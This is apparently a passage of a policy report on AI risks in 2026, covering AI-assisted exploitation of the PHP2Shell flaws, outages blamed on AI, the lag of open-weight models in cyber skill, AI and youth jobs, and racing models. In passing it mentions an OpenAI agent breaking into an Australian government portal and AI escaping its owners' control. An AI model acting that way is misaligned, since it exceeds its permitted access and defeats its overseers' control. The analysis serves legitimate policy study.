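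The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that could not install the patch to take their systems offline. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that organisations including Japan's finance ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation shut down websites. The Australian Signals Directorate took down the website where it published its advice. Costin Raiu, a security researcher quoted by Mint, warned that every vulnerable web server on the internet could be hacked.

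The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, and millions by the next day. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any succeed, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. On 26 October there was still no widespread exploitation. A researcher at the company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers that he had made easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

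The security company Dream later found that an attacker had taken full control of 24 firewalls, devices that guard the edge of a network, in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream saw signs that the attacker had used AI-assisted tools but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*, the attacker obtained a stored password inside the US organisation's network and then tried to get into every user's account. As of mid-November, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

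That count is a minimum. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. Still, millions of attempts had produced very few known victims, mainly because an exploit built for one server rarely works on another unless attackers adapt it to that server's exact software.

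AI may weaken that protection. Hacktron, a security company, tested how long the adaptation takes with AI models. Frontier models did it in hours, while the open-weight models it tried failed. Quick patching and the difficulty of the attack may both have helped in October, but only quick patching would still help against an attacker whose model can do the adaptation.

### Blaming AI for the November outages

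In November, technical failures cut Americans off from email, flights and bank accounts within a week, and the reaction showed how readily people blame AI for a disruption.

| Date | What failed | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | All US flight departures, for more than four hours | Data flooded a router while a contractor was upgrading telecommunications lines |
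| 16 November | Online banking at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, with trouble after security patching |

On 16 November Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said on television that AI had probably caused the outages. He based this on a conversation with an unnamed person in the technology industry, who believed that AI programs that repair their own code were overloading older systems. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) also reports that he said the incidents were unrelated and that he was 98 per cent certain they were not a cyberattack. Microsoft denied that AI or agents had caused its outage. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there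 was "zero evidence" that the failures were linked or that hostile actors had caused them, and declined to speculate about AI, according to The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026).

Laura Loomer, a political activist, went further than Mullin and claimed without evidence that the outages were a coordinated cyberattack, according to The Korea Times' *Rubio says there's 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026). Bots spread similar theories, according to research reported by Axios and quoted in Political Wire's *Bots Amplified Conspiracy Theories About Tech Outages* (2026).

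TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports a calculation by Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. Large failures happen often enough that several will occasionally fall in the same week by chance, though the timing made a common cause seem likely. A few companies also run the cloud and payment systems that many other services depend on, so one fault can cause what look like several separate outages.

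AI contributed indirectly to one of these failures. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's network went down because some systems did not restart properly after the patching that followed the PHP alert. AI had helped find the PHP flaws, which gave defenders more urgent work. Senator Mark Warner, a critic of the administration's record on AI, also thought the disruptions were probably side effects of attempts to make systems safer.

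The official explanations come mostly from the organisations whose systems failed, and some are incomplete. The FBI was helping to review the flight stoppage, and investigators had not determined its root cause by 18 November. A cyberattack did hit an unclassified CIA system that month, one that handles publicly available information. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that an anonymous source told the Associated Press about the attack, but that it was unclear who was responsible. Neither the undetermined root cause nor the unidentified attacker is evidence that AI caused the outages.

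### Measured harm

Test scores show what a model can do under set conditions, and counts of attempted attacks show how active attackers are, but neither measures damage. Check Point, a security company, reported that the PHP flaws had "affected" 10 per cent of organisations worldwide and 14 per cent in Europe. Those figures probably count organisations that somebody tried to attack, rather than successful break-ins, given how few break-ins anyone had confirmed by mid-November.

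The visible damage in October came largely from precautions. Websites went offline, staff worked through emergency updates, and the public temporarily lost access to services. AI helped cause this disruption by finding the flaws, but its findings also led to patches for weaknesses that had been in the code for more than a decade. Counting only the disruption would exaggerate the harm, because the patches may have prevented attacks.

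Individual attacks are hard to attribute to AI. On 2 November an attacker sent a malicious update to about 2,950 servers through cPGuard, a security product for web hosting companies, and took the records of about 7,900 customers. OPSShield, which makes cPGuard, said the attack's speed, about ten hours from first probe to fake update, reflected attackers' use of AI tools. Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026) reports that the company had not yet worked out how the attacker got the key needed to publish updates. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because a skilled team that prepares in advance can also move quickly.

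Attackers were already fast before they had capable AI. In December 2021 they began exploiting a flaw called Log4Shell across the internet within days of its disclosure. In July 2026 WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, published a security update, and attackers were probing for the flaw by the next morning. *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026), from the security company ELLIO, describes mass exploitation in under 48 hours, based on more than 11,500 sessions on the company's decoy servers. To show what AI added, researchers would need to compare many flaws of similar difficulty over several years, not just the fastest cases.

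AI's share of financial losses is even harder to establish. The FBI's annual totals for internet crime, for example, come from victims' complaints, and victims often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a message. Losses that involve AI also differ from losses that AI caused. If thieves steal $100 million with AI-written messages but would have stolen $80 million with their own, AI was involved in all $100 million but added only $20 million. If AI only let them steal the same amount with half as many people, it added nothing to that year's losses, although the lower cost might attract more thieves the next year.

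Any published figure for AI's share needs an explanation of how investigators identified the AI and what they assumed would have happened without it. There is strong evidence that AI has already increased attackers' abilities, but much weaker evidence that it has greatly increased total losses, though the evidence will always lag somewhat behind events because victims are slow to discover break-ins.

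### How long can restrictions on closed models help?

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, ban users or limit access to people it trusts. A company that releases an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded it. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

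The effect of restricting closed models therefore depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. On 16 October Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The leading open-weight model in its comparison, GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had in the spring. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests and models, so Epoch AI's slightly longer estimate does not show that the gap had widened again.

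Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 April with a new level of hacking skill and lets only trusted defenders use it. At the lag Epoch AI measured, anyone could download an equally skilled model by October. A year-long restriction would therefore keep the company's model from ordinary users for six months after attackers could use an equivalent one. The restriction might stay effective a little longer, because some developers train open-weight models on the answers of closed ones and would have fewer answers to copy.

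A six-month head start would have been long enough to write the fix for PHP, but not to install it everywhere. PHP's developers released patches about ten weeks after Calif's report. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that about 1.5 million of 2.6 million servers reported a version of PHP for which no fix was available.

Some commentators think the head start is already gone. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just warned that AI was speeding up threats, and Uren took their warning to mean the same thing. Small Wars Journal also describes GLM-5.2 as having abilities like those of Mythos. Government tests support a more modest claim. CAISI,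 a US government body that evaluates AI models, found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but its full assessment judged the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. If defenders get access first, a lag of months gives them time to fix important software, though it won't stop attackers from eventually getting the same ability.

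Open-weight developers can lengthen the lag. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

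The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because much of what a model learns about repairing software also applies to breaking it. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power and suitable data could now try to train the model on what the company left out.

### The balance of attack and defence

On 22 October Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, the shared components programmers use to build larger programs. Ordinary testing tries a sample of inputs, while a proof can establish that a program will never fail in a particular way for any input the proof covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Specialists once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating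 system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work on far more programs, including some that Claude had to repair before it could prove anything about them.

These proofs cover less than the word "secure" suggests. One shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error, provided that the programs do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. Such a proof does not protect against an employee handing over a password or an administrator setting up a server badly. But memory errors are a serious class of flaw, and both PHP flaws were memory errors. If developers can rule out such errors in widely used code, attackers with better models will gain nothing by searching for them there.

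That may give defenders a long-term advantage. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a good patch removes that flaw for everyone who installs it. If AI helps developers remove flaws faster than they add new ones, attackers will have fewer to exploit. In the meantime, attackers benefit from every delay between when a flaw is discovered and when its patch is installed, and AI has shortened the time they need to exploit the flaw. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI agents to study security patches and exploit the weaknesses those patches reveal.

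Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. The foundation that maintains PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). After July its security team published 15 flaws and also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The developers had left the 2024 warning unresolved partly because they could not agree on a fix that would keep other software working. The foundation is revising its procedures so that a majority vote can settle such disagreements.

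## Is AI costing people their jobs?

Junior programmers are paid largely for the same skills that let AI find and repair software flaws. By late 2026, young people in the United States and France were finding fewer openings in programming, office work and other occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. AI is probably part of the reason, but economists disagree about how much it contributed. The main studies found no sign that AI had reduced total employment.

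### How AI affects employment

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do, or help with, a large share of its tasks. A highly exposed worker may lose their job, do it faster, or notice no change because the employer has not bought the software.

AI has two opposing effects on the number of jobs, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor). It can replace workers whose tasks it automates, and it can make workers more productive, which encourages employers to hire. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If AI lets each translator at an agency do twice as much work, the agency needs half as many translators for the same orders. But if lower prices lead customers to order three times as much, it needs 50% more translators than before.

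AI also creates new work, such as building and running data centres, but those jobs often don't go to the people who lost their old ones. An unemployed translator in Lille, for example, is unlikely to become an electrician in Texas.

An employer can also shrink its staff without dismissing anyone. Suppose ten of an office's 50 clerks leave each year for other jobs or retirement. If AI takes over some of the work and the manager replaces only four of them, the office has 44 clerks by the end of the year. Layoff statistics don't record the six lost jobs, and the people who would have filled them never find out. Most of those people would probably have been young, because people at the start of their careers depend most on new openings.

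### Three national studies

Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked for these effects in national data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, combined official hiring records with a survey of firms. Statistics Canada used its labour force surveys, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. All three compared the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the first half or summer of 2026.

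| Country | Age group | What the study measured | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22–25 | Number employed | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France | 21–29 | New permanent contracts | Down 28% | Down 8% |
| Canada | 15–29 | Hiring rate | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The American and French figures suggest that young workers in jobs exposed to AI did worse than their peers. But in Canada, hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure.

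### The American payroll data

The American study is the best known of the three, mostly for its finding that employment of exposed young workers was 19 per cent below that of their peers. About half of that gap is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that exposed occupations missed. For every 100 young people in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. If those occupations had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, there would have been 110, so employment was 19 per cent lower than it would have been.

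The records come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so growth among older workers more than offset their losses. Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap.

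The firms mainly hired fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed, whereas layoffs would have had the opposite effect. Base pay hardly changed. The decline in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear to the same degree where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One possible reason beginners suffer first is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks and manuals than at what they learn from years of practice.

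Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed in a critique of an earlier version of the study. Interest rates are one rival explanation. Higher rates discourage hiring by making borrowing more expensive, and rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. But the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI was still about 18 percentage points after accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

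Education is harder to account for in the study. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. If graduate jobs suffered because AI is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, and 18 is closer to the truth. If they suffered for some other reason, such as the pandemic's damage to students' learning, 9 is closer.

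The pandemic also helped the occupations most exposed to AI, because office staff could work from home in 2020 and waiters could not. By the middle of that year, young workers in the most exposed jobs had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed. They have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, and had happened by the time ChatGPT came out. That reversal does not explain the other 17 points.

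It is also unclear whether the gap is as large outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where both exceed 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's customers are also larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found similar jobs at small companies that the sample leaves out. The evidence of a gap is therefore strong for white-collar industries but much weaker for the American economy as a whole.

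### France and Canada

In France, permanent hiring of people in their twenties fell by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. This gap of 20.8 points shrank with age, to 3.8 points among workers over 50, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Among software developers and computer engineers in their twenties, permanent hiring fell by 42 per cent. Hiring of young people on all contracts fell by 22.1 per cent in exposed occupations and rose by 1 per cent in the comparison group, so employers did not simply switch to temporary contracts. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the drop in exposed occupations at 75,000 permanent contracts in a year.

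The French gap is about the same size as the American one, but the French figures count people starting work, while the American ones count people in work. Fewer young people in France were leaving jobs too. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed. The fall in both hiring and departures is bad for graduates looking for a first job but good for people who already have one, and it means the number in work may have changed much less than the hiring figures suggest.

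The French study also compared about 6,000 firms, of which about 600 said in early 2026 that they used AI intensively. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that hiring of young people at these 600 had followed a weaker trend since 2022 than at other firms, though their total employment had not fallen significantly by comparison. This check is useful because it looks at which firms use AI, not just which could. But the survey asked about AI use only in 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so firms that were already hiring fewer beginners for other reasons may have been quicker to adopt AI.

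Statistics Canada found that hiring and job separations since 2022 were mostly within their historical range or continued older trends. The hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. But it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected. He also said that American tariffs and large changes in immigration make any effect of AI hard to isolate.

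### Why the results differ

Canada may differ from the other two countries partly because the studies measured the problem differently. A hiring rate compares new hires with the number of people already employed, so it can hold steady while both numbers fall. If a group of 1,000 workers gains 32 new hires in a month, the rate is 3.2 per cent. If the group later shrinks to 800 and gains 24, the rate is 3.0 per cent, although hiring has fallen by a quarter. This probably does not explain the whole Canadian result, because Statistics Canada found weak employment growth among young people whether or not AI could do their jobs.

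The studies also cover different age groups. The Canadian study includes teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants, while the American study starts at 22, when many graduates look for their first office job. If shops and restaurants cut back for reasons unrelated to AI, hiring in the Canadian study's less exposed group falls, and exposed jobs look better by comparison.

The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations were increasingly struggling to find work. Both Canadian findings can be true, because employers may be filling exposed jobs at nearly the usual rate while more people compete for each one.

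None of these studies can rule out that something other than AI hurt the same occupations at the same time. Remote work is a strong candidate, because the jobs people can do from home are often the ones AI can do, and managers may be reluctant to train a beginner they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler found in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat that analysis with payroll data, the link remained. They suspect the results differ because the data differ.

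General weakness in hiring probably matters more than either. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that a shortage of openings added 2.9 percentage points to unemployment among Americans aged 18 to 24 between April 2023 and late 2025. Employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills added 1.1 points, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland* reports that an Irish government expert group thought AI was likely to be behind some of the recent weakness in youth employment, but said it was too early to be definitive.

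On balance, there is moderate evidence that AI has reduced openings for beginners in office and technical work. The pattern appears in different data from two countries and is weaker among older workers. In the United States, it is strongest where people use AI to automate tasks. Remote work and interest rates do not easily explain all of these findings.

### Unemployment and layoffs

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But employers were not hiring much, and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Graduates can struggle to find work in such a market even though few people are losing their jobs.

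Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so companies blamed AI for about 0.3 per cent of the total.

Goldman Sachs also estimated that construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure does not show that AI created 111,000 jobs, because the layoffs are a running total over three and a half years, while the construction figure counts current jobs. Many of the people laid off have since found other work, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

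Employers' explanations for layoffs are weak evidence. A company that lays people off because of poor sales may tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, and a company that has replaced staff with AI may prefer not to say so. Layoff counts also leave out jobs that companies decided not to fill, which is where the payroll data show the largest effect.

Employers may also be acting on what they expect AI to do. In a survey of 200 executives in Canada by the law firm Littler (2026), 36 per cent said they had reduced hiring or were doing so because of "actual or anticipated" growth in AI use, and 33 per cent said they had cut staff or were doing so for the same reason. Job losses based on expectations are still real, but employers may have to hire again if the software does less than they expected. Most of the employers had several reasons. Among those that had taken some action on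 staffing in response to business pressures, 83 per cent said disruption from American tariffs had contributed.

### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the jobs chatbots do most directly, so call centres should show the effects of AI early. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

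The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call centre industries, seems to contradict this. Its industry association says that contact centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). But call centre employment can grow in one country while the world total falls, if companies close call centres in Ohio and move the remaining work to Manila. The figure also covers only one year and includes firms that do accounting, data processing and other office work for foreign clients, and the association has an interest in reporting growth.

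A fall of 5.3 per cent in almost three years is slow for the occupation that many people expected AI to replace first. But it follows a decade of growth, and the lower pay shows that finding another job does not always make up for losing the old one.

### What the ILO and the IMF recommend

The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) expects AI to change more jobs than it eliminates. In *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues estimated that one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3 per cent of jobs are in the most exposed category. Most jobs in that category are clerical, and women hold more of them than men do. The ILO recommends that governments, employers and unions negotiate how workplaces introduce AI.

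The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economies, gave a higher estimate. In *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) found that about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in rich countries were exposed to AI, and that roughly half of the exposed jobs in rich countries could benefit from it. They recommended stronger social safety nets and retraining everywhere, and investment in digital infrastructure and skills in poorer countries. The two sets of figures differ mainly because they are based on different definitions of exposure.

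Both assessments predate the 2026 employment data, and they estimate which tasks AI could affect, not how many people will lose work. Neither organisation asked for emergency measures. Their recommendations would be useful even if AI had a small effect, because workers also lose jobs to trade, recessions and older kinds of automation.

### How fast is too fast?

Rich countries already have policies for people who lose their jobs, mainly unemployment benefits, job centres and retraining. Whether these can cope depends on how many people lose work each month and how quickly they find it again. If both rates stay constant, unemployment settles at

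u = s / (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job each month. With s at 1.1 per cent and f at 26 per cent, unemployment is about 4 per cent, close to the American rate. The table shows what happens if AI pushes more people out of work, and what happens if finding a new job also becomes half as likely.

| Extra workers AI displaces each year | Unemployment if 26% find work each month | Unemployment if 13% find work each month |
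|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| 5 in 100 | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| 10 in 100 | 6.9% | 12.9% |

In this calculation, halving the chance of finding a job raises unemployment more than displacing an extra tenth of all workers every year. It would also leave more people without work when their benefits run out. Most American states pay regular unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. If the share of unemployed people who find work each month fell from 26 to 13 per cent, the share still looking after six months would rise from about 16 to 43 per cent. The real outcome could be worse, because the formula leaves out people who stop looking and treats everyone as equally likely to be hired.

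Ordinary policy could probably cope if AI displaced an extra 1 per cent of workers a year. It would struggle badly at about 5 per cent a year if hiring were also weak, since unemployment would pass 10 per cent, about the worst level the United States reached after the 2008 financial crisis. Retraining would help little at that speed, because a course can take a year or two and AI might be able to do the new work before the course ends.

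The losses so far are much smaller. Even if AI caused the entire gap in the payroll data and ADP's customers were typical of the whole economy, the missing jobs for young people would be about a third of 1 per cent of the workforce a year. Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute estimated that AI could displace 7 per cent of the country's jobs in the short to medium term. Spread over five years, that would be 1.4 per cent a year, which would be difficult but probably manageable if other employers were hiring.

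Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. The employment data don't yet point to losses on that scale, but they cover AI systems that employers had adopted by mid-2026, and newer ones can do more. Genre and Parpais, who analysed a central bank survey of about 7,000 companies, found that French firms expect AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

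The evidence therefore supports preparation and better measurement, but not emergency action on employment. Some preparation is worth doing now, because ordinary policy misses the people who seem to be affected most. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job usually gets nothing. Longer benefits would not help that graduate, but apprenticeships or a temporary subsidy for employers who hire beginners might. Governments could also pass laws now that automatically extend benefits when unemployed people take longer to find work. These laws would cost little if the pessimistic forecasts turned out to be wrong.

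Better measurement would require frequent records of age and occupation for all workers, not just those whose employers use one payroll company. Researchers should also survey firms about when they started using AI, to check whether hiring changed before or after. The clearest sign of trouble would be rising layoffs among experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI, because slow hiring could no longer explain the losses. The national payroll data do not show this, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

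## Which of the three problems need action across borders?

A government can provide apprenticeships, hiring subsidies and longer unemployment benefits without another country's agreement. It has much less power over an AI agent that a foreign company has lost track of, or a criminal who attacks its hospitals from abroad. But many cross-border harms still have good national remedies, so AI's global reach does not by itself justify a treaty.

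### Testing for a cross-border problem

Suppose a safety rule would cost a country's AI companies $100 million a year and prevent $60 million of damage at home and $300 million abroad. The rule is worth far more than it costs, but a government that counts only its own citizens' losses will ignore the $300 million, which is an externality, and reject the rule. Other countries can change that decision only by offering something in return for adopting the rule or threatening something worse if the government refuses.

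A concern calls for joint action only when the harm spreads abroad, the country it comes from has too little reason to prevent it, and the victims cannot cheaply defend themselves. If a rule cost a country less than the $150 million of damage it prevented there, the government would adopt it alone and other countries would benefit for free. A treaty would also be unnecessary if those other countries could protect themselves for a few million dollars.

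The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a small example of a problem that crosses borders. The agent belonged to OpenAI, an American company, and the files belonged to the Australian government, which could not tell OpenAI how to monitor its agents. But Australia might have prevented the break-in itself with better security on the portal.

A worldwide loss of control would also harm the country where it began. That gives the country a strong reason to prevent it, but perhaps not strong enough. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. If a precaution cost Americans $500 billion and spared the world an expected $10 trillion of harm, the world as a whole would be much better off. But if the harm fell evenly on everyone, only $400 billion of it would fall on Americans, so a government that considered only its own people would reject the precaution.

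Cyberattacks pass the test more easily, because attackers can work from countries whose police will leave them alone. For example, the victims of the firewall attacks that followed the PHP alert cannot have the attacker arrested if he lives in a country that refuses to help. When a state's own hackers are responsible, the attack is often meant to harm foreigners, and other countries have to deter that state or bargain with it.

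Job losses mostly don't need action across borders. When a company in Ohio replaces its clerks with software, the United States loses their income tax and pays their benefits, and the clerks vote in American elections. The government therefore has good reason to help them, and it can pay for that help by taxing what the company saves.

Outsourced services are an exception. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $10 million a year, then replaces it with an AI service from California that costs $3 million. The Philippines loses $10 million a year. The bank saves $7 million and the AI company receives $3 million, so all the gains are in the United States, where the Philippine government cannot easily tax them to help the people who lost their jobs.

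AI companies can also move their profits abroad, by transferring the rights to their software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and reporting much of their profit there. A government that hoped to fund retraining by taxing AI profits might find few to tax, and if it raised its rate, other countries could attract the companies by keeping theirs low. To limit this competition, more than 130 countries and territories agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals, although the G7 governments agreed in 2025 to exempt American groups from its main rules. International help with jobs therefore belongs mainly in tax negotiations and development aid, as a treaty on frontier models would do little for workers who lose their jobs, such as call centre staff in Manila.

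### Two states that can race or restrain

Fear of a rival can stop a government from restraining its companies, even if it wants to. In this example, two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain AI development or race. Each cell shows how good the outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

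Now suppose that racing by one or both states creates a one-in-ten chance of a disaster in which each would lose 20. The expected loss is 2, so each state's payoff falls by 2 in every cell where at least one races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B shows restraint, A now does better by doing the same, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither state gains by breaking it. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, because it gets −1 instead of −2, so mutual racing is also stable. This is called a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

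In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise not to race achieves little without enforcement, because each state gains by cheating even when certain that the other will keep its word. A penalty of 2 for racing would solve the problem, since racing would then bring only 2 or −1, and restraint would always be better. But no world government exists to impose the penalty.

In the trust dilemma, neither state wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping its promise, so each needs reassurance that the other will restrain. If p is the chance that B restrains, A expects 5p − 2 from restraint and 3p − 1 from racing, so A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. With a shared loss of 4 instead of 2, a chance of one in four would be enough. Inspections can provide this confidence without penalties, because a state caught racing gains nothing once the other resumes racing too.

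*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be a trust dilemma. States would race only if they expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, but a system powerful enough to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control.

The same work gives an example of how this reasoning can fail. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad and care only about national survival, they will choose the 10 per cent risk and race. The shared danger gives them a reason to hold back only if they believe that their restraint would make China's more likely.

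The right payoff table depends on what leaders believe. A government that expects AI to bring faster growth and better weapons, but no shared disaster, faces a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), get a trust dilemma by assigning each state a payoff of 5 when neither races and a lone racer only 3. They chose these values to make their view of the dangers clear, and the values are not measurements.

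### What the racing models assume

More detailed models show what makes a race more dangerous. The best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

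A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, these effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ is the range of skill among them compared with what a team could gain by dropping all precautions. Hostility, e, runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the formulas with μ at 1.

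| Teams | Hostility | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
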